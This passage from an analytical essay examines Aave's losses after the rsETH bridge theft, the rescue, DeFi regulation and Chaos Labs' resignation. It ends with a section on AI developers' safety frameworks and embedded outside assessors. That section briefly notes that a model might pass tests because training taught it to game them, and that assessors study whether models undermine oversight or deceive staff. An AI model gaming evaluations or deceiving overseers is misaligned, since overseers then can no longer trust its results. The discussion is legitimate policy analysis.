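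A borrower who had pledged $100 of rsETH and owed $93 would now have collateral worth $84.88. Even if liquidators sold all of it at that price, the depositors who had supplied the ether would be left with about $8 of bad debt.

At the old limit of 72%, the same borrower would have owed no more than $72, and the sale would have covered the loan with almost $13 to spare. The thief could also have borrowed only about $159 million against the tokens pledged on Aave, instead of $193 million. The lower limit would have protected Aave from a loss of this size spread across all holders, though not from every outcome.

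### Why the estimate was $123.7 million or $230.1 million

Nobody had decided in advance who would bear a loss on the bridge. Kelp's staked ether still backed the original tokens on Ethereum, but the copies on other chains had lost most of their backing. Aave therefore modelled two outcomes. In one, every holder lost 15.12%. In the other, the originals kept their full value and each copy kept 26.46% of its value, because only 40,373 tokens backed the 152,577 copies.

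The table shows the bad debt in Aave's ether pools on the worst-affected blockchains, with its share of each pool in brackets. The totals include smaller losses elsewhere.

| Blockchain | All holders share the loss | Only holders of copies lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $91.8 million (1.5%) | None |
| Mantle | $10.4 million (9.5%) | $77.7 million (71.5%) |
| Arbitrum | $10.3 million (3.1%) | $88.4 million (26.7%) |
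| Base | $6.1 million (3.0%) | $47.5 million (23.3%) |
| Ink | $1.7 million (2.2%) | $13.9 million (18.0%) |
| Total for Aave | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |

The same missing tokens, worth about $277 million, could produce such different totals because each loan has some spare collateral, which absorbs the first part of any fall in value. Suppose two borrowers have each pledged $100 and owe $93, and their collateral loses $30 in total. If each borrower's collateral loses $15, the shortfall is $8 on each loan, or $16 in all. If one borrower's collateral loses the entire $30, the shortfall on that loan is $23, and the other borrower's $7 cushion goes unused. Sharing the loss widely also places more of it on rsETH holders who had never borrowed from Aave.

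The choice was Kelp's, and Galaxy Research expected the parties to argue for whatever suited them. A lender with most of its business on Ethereum would do better if only the copies lost value. On Aave's forum, some depositors said that people on other chains had accepted the risk of a bridge in return for lower fees. One replied that Kelp's own documents gave every holder an equal claim on the same pool of assets. Another, who had supplied ether on Arbitrum but never used rsETH, did not see why they should pay for its failure.

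A clearinghouse's default waterfall specifies who will bear losses before anyone defaults. In this case, the argument over who would bear them began two days after the money was lost, and depositors had a strong incentive to withdraw during those two days.

### The rush to withdraw

Depositors left quickly. Within 48 hours, value locked in DeFi fell from about $99.5 billion to $86.3 billion, and Aave's share of that fell from $26.4 billion to $17.9 billion. Aave can pay departing depositors only from money that nobody has borrowed. Once the first depositors had emptied the ether pools, the rest had to wait for borrowers to repay or for new deposits. The rush then spread to dollar stablecoins, where limits on withdrawal applied to about $5.1 billion of deposits.

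Protocols with little or no rsETH also lost deposits. Morpho had only about $1 million of exposure, in two separate markets whose losses could not spread to its other markets, but frightened depositors still withdrew substantial sums.

Aave's managers also had to choose between borrowers and depositors. When a pool is fully lent out, Aave's interest rate normally jumps, which pushes borrowers to repay. The Risk Steward instead cut the top rate on four smaller blockchains from as much as 10.5% to 3%, and later cut rates on the main market. The lower rates avoided the risk of forcing loopers to unwind their positions in a falling market, but they also gave loopers less reason to repay, which kept depositors' money locked up for longer.

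Umbrella, Aave's staked reserve, was less dependable than it seemed because stakers had already given notice to withdraw about 80% of its ether. The ether remained available during the notice period, but stakers could withdraw it if Kelp took longer than 20 days to decide who bore the loss. Aave's service providers recommended a freeze, which would make all the notices expire if it lasted more than 22 days.

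Stakers objected that Aave had promised an automatic system with fixed exit terms. One of them quoted Aave's documentation on the forum, which described Umbrella as removing the need for governance decisions when bad debt appeared. Supporters of the freeze replied that the reserve was for settled losses at Aave and that Kelp and LayerZero should pay first. Both sides had a point, since the stakers had accepted a defined risk for a defined reward, but a reserve that stakers can withdraw before anyone measures the loss does not protect depositors very well.

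Even a full Umbrella would have failed to cover about $38 million of the possible $91.8 million of bad debt in the main ether pool. If only the copies had lost value, Umbrella would have paid nothing, because all the bad debt would have been on blockchains it didn't cover.

### The rescue

Outsiders covered the shortfall, and Umbrella apparently never had to pay. A campaign called DeFi United collected money to restore rsETH's backing and compensate users. By 6 May, contributions had passed $320 million, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). That was more than the thief had taken from the bridge and well above Aave's higher estimate of its bad debt.

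Some of those who helped had a lot to lose themselves. Mantle, whose ether pool on Aave stood to lose 71% in the worse case, proposed a loan to Aave's DAO for up to 36 months. The loan would require collateral and charge the return on staked ether plus one percentage point, according to Value the Markets' *Mantle Proposes ETH Credit Facility to Support Aave DAO Recovery*. The creditors who rescued Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 had similar motives.

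Other measures relied on powers that DeFi's promoters often say it doesn't have. Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, has a twelve-member Security Council for emergencies. Nine of its members voted to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thief's reach. The council could do this because it can rewrite Arbitrum's core contracts without delay, and Galaxy Research points out that nothing limits that power to recovering stolen money. Aave's token holders voted to briefly feed their own protocol a false price for rsETH so that it would liquidate the thief's loans. The seized collateral went to the rescue campaign.

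The seized ether did not go straight back to depositors, because by early May people holding terrorism-related court judgments against North Korea had sued to claim it as payment. One council vote had been enough to recover the ether, but who received it now depended on a legal dispute between creditors that a smart contract could not settle.

The rescue protected depositors better than any standing arrangement in DeFi would have. But nobody was obliged to contribute, and the amount each contributor gave depended on how much they feared what would happen without a rescue. Depositors in a smaller protocol, whose failure threatened fewer wealthy parties, could not count on the same treatment. A successful rescue may also weaken the pressure to build a proper reserve, since the people who should pay for one have just seen others cover the loss.

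### What Aave and its suppliers changed

LayerZero made the most direct change when it announced that it would stop approving messages for any application that relied on a single verifier. These applications had to add another verifier or lose the service, even if they had never suffered a theft, and they could not vote the rule down. This is one of the few cases in DeFi of a supplier setting a minimum standard for its customers, though it covers only the number of verifiers, the setting that had just failed.

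Aave moved fast at first. On 23 April contributors proposed lower loan limits for restaked and bridged tokens, and a limit on how many times an issuer could wrap one token inside another. According to Armada (2026), a daily digest for crypto lenders, they blamed the bad debt on the 93% loan limit for a token four wrappings away from plain ether. The next day Aave's *Risk Stewards* (2026) set out lower caps for dozens of tokens. The cap for ezETH, a rival of rsETH, fell from 120,000 to 20,000.

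In June the risk firm LlamaRisk proposed a four-layer standard for all of Aave's collateral. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, indicated that assets that failed it would be removed, as Armada also reported. The stated reason for a July proposal to retire little-used tokens was Aave's risk framework, rather than a problem with any one asset. This was a better reason than the theft alone, but the markets that the proposal would close entirely held only $12.8 million of deposits, so Aave would lose little by closing them.

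The evidence from decisions about larger sums was mixed. On 15 June, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended raising the deposit cap for osETH, a staked-ether token from the company StakeWise, from 110,000 to 123,000. The typical large depositor had a health factor of 1.02, a cushion of about 2%. In September, Aave considered raising the loan limit for two bitcoin tokens to 81%. A borrower at the limit could then face liquidation after a 4.7% fall in price, down from 6.4% (Wright, 2026, *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*). Those bitcoin tokens are much easier to sell than rsETH, so the higher limit may have been defensible, but the proposal still shows that competition for borrowers had resumed within five months.

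Aave did become more cautious in responding to problems at other projects. At the end of October, Threshold, the issuer of a bitcoin token called tBTC, stopped creating and redeeming it. Basis Desk's *Aave Freezes tBTC Reserve Amid Threshold Pause* (2026) reported that Aave froze new activity in the token but still allowed repayments, withdrawals and liquidations. Aave held $136.5 million of tBTC deposits at the time.

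### The November proposal

On 10 November 2026 LlamaRisk proposed a much larger retreat. Aave's main market would keep only established collateral that is easy to sell, and would freeze tokens that relied on restaking, unusual bridges or complex strategies. According to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026), the affected reserves held $1.33 billion of collateral supporting $1.03 billion of debt.

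LlamaRisk's reasoning covered shared pools as well as the rsETH bridge. Everyone who lends ether to a shared pool takes on the risk of every token that Aave accepts but earns no more for it, while the loopers keep the profit. The proposal would send complicated tokens to Aave V4, a newer version of the protocol that can separate pools and charge borrowers more for riskier collateral. That would correct the incentive that had pushed the limits up. However, V4 was still small, with loans that had only just passed $600 million, against almost $12 billion in Aave's lending markets.

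The headline total also includes rsETH and tBTC, which Aave had already frozen. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) identifies three large new freezes. The figures for LBTC, a bitcoin token, were calculated by subtracting the other amounts from the total.

| Token | Collateral | Debt | Debt per $100 of collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| osETH | $279.4 million | $256.6 million | $92 |
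| LBTC | $177.4 million | $72.1 million | $41 |
| rETH | $81.8 million | $35.4 million | $43 |

Loans against osETH were almost as stretched as those against rsETH had been in April. If osETH lost 15% of its backing, the remaining collateral would fall at least $19 million short of the debt. The freeze would stop new loans but leave the existing ones open. LlamaRisk planned to negotiate voluntary repayments before considering stronger measures, such as higher interest rates.

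The issuers resisted the proposal. StakeWise's founder asked for a separate vote on osETH, and Rocket Pool asked Aave to remove its token, rETH, from the package and review it alone. EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026) reported that, as of 14 November, no date had been set for a vote on the proposal. Rocket Pool's request looks stronger, because Rocket Pool's borrowers owed less than half the value of their collateral, while osETH's loans were the most similar to those that had just failed.

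### Learning or repair

Learning from hacks goes further than repairing what broke. A protocol learns when it uses someone else's failure to correct a different weakness of its own before losing money to it. DeFi has done this best with code. Programmers with no connection to The DAO learned from the theft of its funds and built tools that still catch that kind of mistake.

DeFi's changes to collateral have been closer to repair than to learning. The quick changes in April mostly reduced exposures that had just become frightening. In November, LlamaRisk argued that lenders were carrying risks they did not choose and earned nothing for. That argument is real learning, because it applies to tokens that have not yet failed, but it had not changed the rules by mid-November. The crisis also left DeFi without a reserve shared between protocols or an agreed order for allocating the next loss on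 a bridge.

Aave's token holders had several warnings before April, so lack of knowledge does not explain this well. LayerZero's guidance recommended several verifiers, two of Aave's competitors lent much less against rsETH, and Stream Finance had shown the risk to lenders of accepting a token without checking what backs it. The token holders could have acted on any of these warnings but had no duty to do so, and the higher limit brought in business every day until the bridge failed.

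## Who can require DeFi to manage risk?

Aave's token holders had no duty to manage risk. A legislature or a court could impose that duty on a protocol's token holders. Large depositors could refuse to lend through a protocol without proper safeguards, and risk managers could refuse to work for it. DeFi has faced all three kinds of pressure since 2022, but none has yet produced a general requirement to manage risk.

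### Finding someone to hold responsible

When a bank lends recklessly, its supervisor knows which company to fine and which directors to question. In 2005, the New York Fed could summon fourteen dealers over their unsigned trades because it knew who they were. In a lending protocol, several groups share control of the program that holds the deposits, and a regulator would have some difficulty regulating each of them.

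| Who | What they control | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | New versions of the code | They may have given up the power to change the old one |
| Token holders | Loan limits, spending and contractors | Many are anonymous, and many never vote |
| Emergency council | The power to freeze activity | Making it liable gives protocols a reason not to have one |
| Website operator | The page most customers use | The program keeps running without the page |
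| Licensed exchange or app | Its own customers' access | It does not set the protocol's loan limits |

A few protocols have nobody in charge because their developers destroyed the keys needed to change them. Many others keep administrator privileges, upgrade controls and concentrated voting power, as Malta's financial regulator points out in a paper described in Digital Watch's *Malta launches consultation on regulating decentralised finance under MiCA*. The regulator suggests treating decentralisation as a spectrum. Aave would fall well short of the fully decentralised end, because small groups froze a token and cut interest rates within days during the rsETH crisis.

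A spectrum still needs a cut-off, and founders will design their protocols to avoid it. If the law applied wherever one party held more than 20% of the votes, a founder with 30% could avoid the law by moving half their tokens to a friendly foundation, and keep running the protocol as before.

In December 2023, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published nine recommendations on DeFi. It told regulators to identify the people who control a service or have sufficient influence over it, even if the service is labelled decentralised. Regulators should then require those people to manage conflicts of interest and material risks, including technical ones, and should aim for the same results as in conventional finance. These requirements would cover most of what went wrong at Aave. But IOSCO's recommendations aren't binding,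 so each national regulator needs its own legal powers and has to decide how much influence is sufficient.

### The Ooki DAO judgment

An American court has shown that a protocol is still subject to the law after control passes to its voters. The bZx protocol let customers trade with borrowed money, and a company run by its two founders controlled the code. In August 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and one founder told users that this would protect the business from regulators. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading business and failing to check customers' identities. The company and its founders settled for $250,000.

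The DAO had no office or directors, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help box on its website and posted a notice in its forum. Several crypto groups objected that the agency should have found and served actual people. Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, the legal category that covers many clubs. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 Orrick ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and banned it from trading.

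The DAO never defended itself, so the court did not hear full arguments on the merits. The case was about registration and identity checks, so a protocol could comply with the whole judgment and still lend $93 against $100 of a fragile token.

The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted on running the business, which gave holders a reason not to vote. Someone who voted against a reckless loan limit would become a member, while someone with the same number of tokens who ignored the ballot would not. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented partly because she thought this would discourage good governance.

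A private lawsuit over the same protocol came closer to imposing a duty to manage risk. Thieves stole about $55 million from bZx in November 2021 after tricking a developer into opening a malicious file, and customers sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the claim proceed on the theory that the token holders were general partners. Creditors can pursue any general partner for all of a partnership's debt, so someone with $500 of tokens could in principle owe millions. That threat might make a few large, identifiable investors more careful, but it is less likely to influence anonymous holders, because nobody can find them to sue.

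### The American bill

Congress has been trying to write a clearer rule. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would divide most crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. It would also exempt qualifying DeFi activities from some requirements, according to a summary in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The Senate's version focused more on who controls a protocol. It had a category for trading protocols that are not truly decentralised and required the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury to write rules for whoever controls one, according to CryptoDesk's *The CLARITY Act Just Wrote Down What 'Decentralized' Means in US Law* (2026).

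On 15 September 2026 the CLARITY Act's supporters needed 60 Senate votes to begin debate but got 49, with 50 against (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). The vote is poor evidence of what senators think about DeFi, because they never reached the bill's individual provisions. The main changes in the Republicans' last offer to Democrats concerned government officials' own involvement in crypto (Ng, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, 2026).

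The CLARITY Act was still pending in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members arrive in January. Meanwhile, banks and exchanges are looking to the SEC and CFTC for answers, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

Even a quick success would change little at first, because the agencies would have to write the rules. The first American clearing requirement for swaps took effect more than two and a half years after Dodd-Frank. The category is meant for trading protocols, so it might not include a lending protocol such as Aave.

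### The European consultation

The EU's crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), requires exchanges and other service providers to be licensed. Its preamble excludes services that operate in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary, but the law does not define what this means. The exclusion seemed tolerable while DeFi was small. In January 2025 the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), and its securities regulator, ESMA, called DeFi a niche that accounted for 4% of the value of all crypto-assets.

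MiCA does not cover crypto lending either, even when an ordinary company offers it. ESMA confirmed this in June 2026, but added that a licensed firm offering loans alongside its regulated services must still meet its general obligations, such as acting honestly and fairly. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Cryptoasset Lending in the Gaps* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how some more specific rules would apply to lending.

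The European Commission opened a consultation in May 2026 on subjects that include [lending and DeFi vaults], according to The Paypers' *EU weighs MiCA rules for DeFi vaults amid legal uncertainty* (2026). As of late 2026, the EU has not proposed rules for DeFi.

The consultation closed on 30 September, a month later than planned, and will inform a review in 2027 (Roux, 2026, *EU crypto-asset rules consultation extended to Sept. 30*). The law firm Cahill counted 86 questions and stressed that the document does not commit the Commission to any action. The Commission's report is due by 30 June 2027, and any new law would come after that.

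Two of the questions suggest how regulators could act without identifying a person responsible for a protocol. MFSA's *European Commission Consultation on the Review of Regulation*, a summary by Malta's regulator, says the Commission asked whether licensed firms should investigate the protocols they connect clients to, and whether smart contracts need certification schemes. A regulator could then ask a licensed exchange to justify sending customers to Aave without having to decide who runs Aave. Cerha Hempel's *Testing the Boundaries of MiCA’s DeFi Exemption* compares this shift to existing duties to vet financial products.

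Bank regulators took a similarly indirect approach in the 1990s, when they lowered capital requirements for banks with enforceable netting agreements. The European version would be weaker, because a customer with a private wallet can use a protocol without going through any licensed firm.

### Would rules push users somewhere worse?

The industry usually objects that strict rules drive customers to riskier platforms. Brian Armstrong, who runs the American exchange Coinbase, made this argument when the offshore exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, blaming unclear American rules for sending most trading abroad. But the French trade association Adan (2026) welcomed the European consultation as a chance to reach a balanced approach.

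The objection is right that some customers will move to riskier protocols, but a rule can still reduce overall losses if few enough of them do. Suppose DeFi users lose 2% of their money a year to thefts and failures. A new rule cuts losses to 0.5% at the protocols that comply, while losses at the rest are 3%. If a fifth of the money moves to the riskier protocols, the average loss falls to 1%. The average loss would rise only if more than 60% of the money moved. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

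FTX's collapse also provides evidence that regulation can protect the customers it covers. Japanese law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw again in February 2023, long before most other FTX customers recovered anything.

Regulators can also make the riskier platforms harder to use. ESMA wants national authorities to be able to block illicit websites directly, which now often requires a judge's permission (Tasca, 2026, *La ESMA reclama más poderes para congelar criptos sospechosas*). That request was about fraud rather than DeFi, and blocking a website does not stop the program behind it, but it would deter customers who need a website to find the program.

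### Will large customers insist on better standards?

Banks and investment funds have compliance departments that can veto a deposit. Chaos Labs argued in its resignation post that institutions will not put money into a protocol they can't defend to those departments, and that a little extra interest is never worth risking the principal. If so, protocols that want institutional money will have to raise their standards even if no law requires it.

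The arithmetic supports the second half of that claim. A fund that lends $20 million of ether on Aave because it pays 0.2 percentage points more than a safer protocol earns an extra $40,000 a year. If lenders had shared the 1.5% loss that threatened Aave's main ether pool in April, the fund would have lost $300,000, or seven and a half years of the extra interest.

But instead of demanding a reserve, the fund can watch the protocol closely and plan to be among the first depositors to leave, who get all their money back. This costs it little, whereas a reserve would reduce its interest every year and protect its competitors as well.

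Depositors' behaviour before and after the theft fits this better than the hopeful version. Aave's high limit on rsETH was public from January, yet depositors as a group tolerated it for three months, then rushed to withdraw after the theft. Blockchain addresses don't reveal which depositors were institutions, so the withdrawals can't show how compliance departments behaved.

Mantle had more bargaining power than most when it offered Aave's DAO a loan, and the reported terms protected Mantle as a creditor. Lenders to ordinary companies often go further and restrict what the borrower may do until it repays.

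Customers can also ask for a separate market with better terms. In August 2025 Aave Labs, which develops the protocol, opened one called Horizon, where institutions borrow stablecoins against tokenised funds. Separate markets have advantages, as Morpho's showed during the rsETH crisis.

So customer pressure may well improve individual pools. The dealers who had nearly lost money on Long-Term Capital Management reacted similarly. They took more collateral for themselves and left others to build the shared fund.

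Institutions also depend on others for information. Chaos Labs wrote that it had travelled to meet prospective institutional clients and prepared due-diligence material for them at Aave Labs' request. Compliance officers reading that material were relying on a firm that was paid by Aave and was helping to win their business.

### Chaos Labs resigns

Chaos Labs had managed risk for Aave since November 2022, while the value locked in the protocol grew from $5.2 billion to more than $26 billion. On 6 April 2026 it announced it was leaving. It wrote that other experienced contractors had already left, and that the new version of the protocol, V4, would need new risk systems while the old version still needed constant attention. It also said it had lost money on the work for three years.

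Its post compared the budget with Aave's 2025 revenue of $142 million:

| | Yearly amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing budget | $3 million | 2.1% |
| Increase that Aave Labs supported | $5 million | 3.5% |
| Chaos Labs' minimum | $8 million | 5.6% |
| What it says banks spend | $8.5–14.2 million | 6–10% |

The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks. Chaos Labs cited no source for the range, which includes compliance as well as risk management, and a bank has to do much more compliance work than Aave does. The $3 million was also one contractor's budget, and Aave paid for other risk work, including LlamaRisk's.

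The gap between the offer and the minimum, $3 million a year, is better compared with what Aave stood to lose. The lower estimate of its bad debt in April was $123.7 million, about 41 times that gap, so the extra money would have been worth spending if it had even a modest chance of preventing one such loss. It is doubtful that it would have prevented the April loss, because Aave had raised the rsETH limit before Chaos Labs left.

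Chaos Labs' claim of no material bad debt in over three years also needs care, because bad debt counts only lenders' losses. One forum member replied that an error in the firm's oracle had caused the liquidation of 10,938 staked-ether tokens belonging to borrowers. Liquidators made 512 ether from this, and the DAO would have to reimburse most of it.

Chaos Labs' complaint about the law may matter more than the budget. It wrote in the post that nothing defines what a risk manager or vault curator owes when a protocol fails, and that no safe harbour protects one that has done its job properly. A risk manager earning a fixed fee could face a claim many times larger than its fee. This gives careful firms more reason to turn down the work than careless firms or those with nothing to lose.

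### Aave's reply

Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder, gave a different account in Aave Labs' reply, *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*. He said Chaos Labs had asked to be the only risk manager, to make its vaults the exclusive default in Aave's deals with other businesses, and to supply more of the protocol's prices. Aave Labs refused all three. He argued that two risk managers made Aave more resilient than one.

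He added on social media that Chaos Labs had already been winding down its work for other protocols (yyctrader, *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*). He would not approve $8 million without evidence of the extra workload.

Aave Labs had the better argument on exclusivity, because a firm that supplies prices, sells vaults and sets loan limits would be judging its own products. One forum member pointed out that a large bank would separate its risk managers from the people who earn its profits.

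The argument for two managers depends on how independent they are. If each misses a dangerous setting one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only one time in 25. If they use the same data and answer to the same client, both may miss it nearly one time in five. Having two managers had not stopped Aave from raising the rsETH limit. Aave also let one leave before it had found another, which left it without the second opinion it was defending.

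The dispute also makes it unclear who the client was. Token holders formally hire Aave's contractors, but the founder's company, Aave Labs, negotiated the budget. Tiger Research (2026) describes months of conflict in which critics alleged that addresses they tied to Aave Labs had swung close votes, including a 52.58% vote to pay the company $42.5 million and 75,000 of Aave's tokens. If the company does have a decisive say over a risk manager's contract, the risk manager can hardly be independent of it.

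### Certificates and emergency volunteers

Security researchers have tried to build standards that do not depend on one client. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, an industry group, published the first version of its EthTrust specification in 2022. The specification has three levels. Automated tools can check most of the first, the second needs a human reviewer, and the third also requires checking that the code works as documented. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit, has worked on certification for matters outside the code, such as who holds a protocol's keys and how it responds to an attack.

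SEAL's work on operations addresses the larger source of recent losses, but a protocol can fail every test, or never take one, and still accept deposits. The European idea of certification could change that if licensed firms had to favour certified protocols. According to Cerha Hempel, certification would include checking that an application deals robustly with weaknesses in its code. The choice of tests would matter a great deal, because Aave's code worked as designed in April and would probably have passed a test of code alone.

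SEAL also runs an emergency line, SEAL 911, through which a protocol under attack can reach experienced volunteers. A friendly hacker who sees a theft in progress may be able to take the remaining money before the thief does, but could then be prosecuted. A protocol that adopts SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement gives permission for such rescues in advance, names an address for the returned money and sets the reward.

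This is the closest DeFi has come to ISDA's protocols, which also let many parties accept the same terms before they need them. It provides no new money, and it works only if rescuers have time to act, which they did not have when the rsETH bridge paid out.

### When the only sanction is to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is useful for thinking about resignations like this one. People who are unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave, and their complaints carry more weight if the organisation fears losing them. But those who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

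Aave showed little concern about losing Chaos Labs. Kulechov wrote that the protocol would operate as normal, and LlamaRisk said it was ready to fill any gaps. Aave's token rose 5% that day, though the whole market was rising. Depositors could learn from the resignation that an informed insider was unhappy, twelve days before many of them wanted to withdraw their money. But they had no good way to tell whether Chaos Labs had left on principle or because it had failed to win exclusive terms, since either would have looked much the same.

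Auditors of listed companies have a stronger version of the same sanction. When an auditor resigns in the United States, the company must normally announce it within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements between them. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with what the company said. The company also has to find a replacement, because it can't file its annual accounts without an audit. Clerks who handle swap collateral have a similar but smaller power, since they can hold up a transfer until someone signs the right document.

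DeFi's risk managers have no common standard for when a successor should refuse the job. LlamaRisk did nothing improper by staying, and may have judged the budget correctly. But if the profession had agreed on the minimum work needed for a protocol of Aave's size, depositors could have checked whether $5 million would pay for it, and Aave might have struggled to hire anyone for less. Even then, Aave could have kept taking deposits without a risk manager.

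## How mature are AI developers' deployment practices?

Frontier AI developers, like Aave's token holders, have mostly set their own limits and chosen the outsiders who check them. But regulators can easily identify who is in charge at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because they have directors, offices and bank accounts. Legislatures have begun to impose duties on the companies.

Deployment starts well before a product reaches customers. Developers use new models internally to write code and do research, and test the models with tools that can reach other computers. Some of the incidents of 2026 happened at that stage, so safeguards that applied only at launch would not have covered them.

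### What the safety frameworks share

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. For example, a model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The framework defines a threshold for this capability, such as giving real help to a person with only basic training, and the developer tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards before release, which usually include filters on the model's answers and tighter protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

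In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Most included capability thresholds, security measures for model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for stopping.

Developers' risk thresholds differ. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets critical levels for each kind of capability. Those kinds include harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list earlier that year. A model that was unusually good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger extra safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

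Swap dealers could share a contract because they agreed on what counted as a default, but AI developers have no equally firm agreement on how to measure danger. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace part of the problem to existing AI standards, most of which predate general-purpose systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing developers because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on today's tests only because its training taught it to game them.

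The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing developers have to a shared rulebook. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. It commits signers to a common process for finding, analysing and reducing severe risks, but each company decides how much risk it will accept. The code resembles the derivatives dealers' 1985 dictionary of terms more than the full contract that followed.

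### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework once committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if it could not provide the safeguards its thresholds required. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. Critics still cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

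The argument has some merit. A swap dealer that refused hedge funds' unapproved transfers risked losing the funds' business. Similarly, a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals without reducing the number of the most dangerous models.

But this is a reason to make the promise conditional on what rivals do, which Anthropic could have done. ISDA's protocols bound a firm only in its dealings with other signatories. A developer could similarly make a promise to pause that takes effect only once named rivals have made the same promise, so it would risk little by signing first.

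Anthropic has since asked for limits that would bind everyone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", and he later proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei may well want such a limit, but until others agree, Anthropic gives up little by supporting it.

The February decision also shows that a voluntary promise gives outsiders little protection. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause while competition was intense, which is when the pledge would have mattered most.

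### Outside assessors move in

In late 2025, outside testers had few rights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers, though some declined, and payment did not depend on the results.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint study. The companies had no right to approve the public version of the report, but they could redact non-public information or leave the study silently. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the study's design and which redactions it resisted. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither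 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

In September, Amodei promised embedded assessors "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. But the companies found it harder to agree to the terms. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both wanted strict control over what the assessors published until at least 5 October, because they feared losing trade secrets.

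Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whom it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact set categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them |
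| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine oversight | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
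| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for studying a model's inner workings during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's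 role looked much like contract work.

Transluce is barred from publishing results on unreleased models, which could hide its most important findings. If it found that an unreleased model deceives the staff who use it, OpenAI's board-level safety committee would get the full report, but the public would not. The committee is a useful check because it oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, but it isn't an outside regulator.

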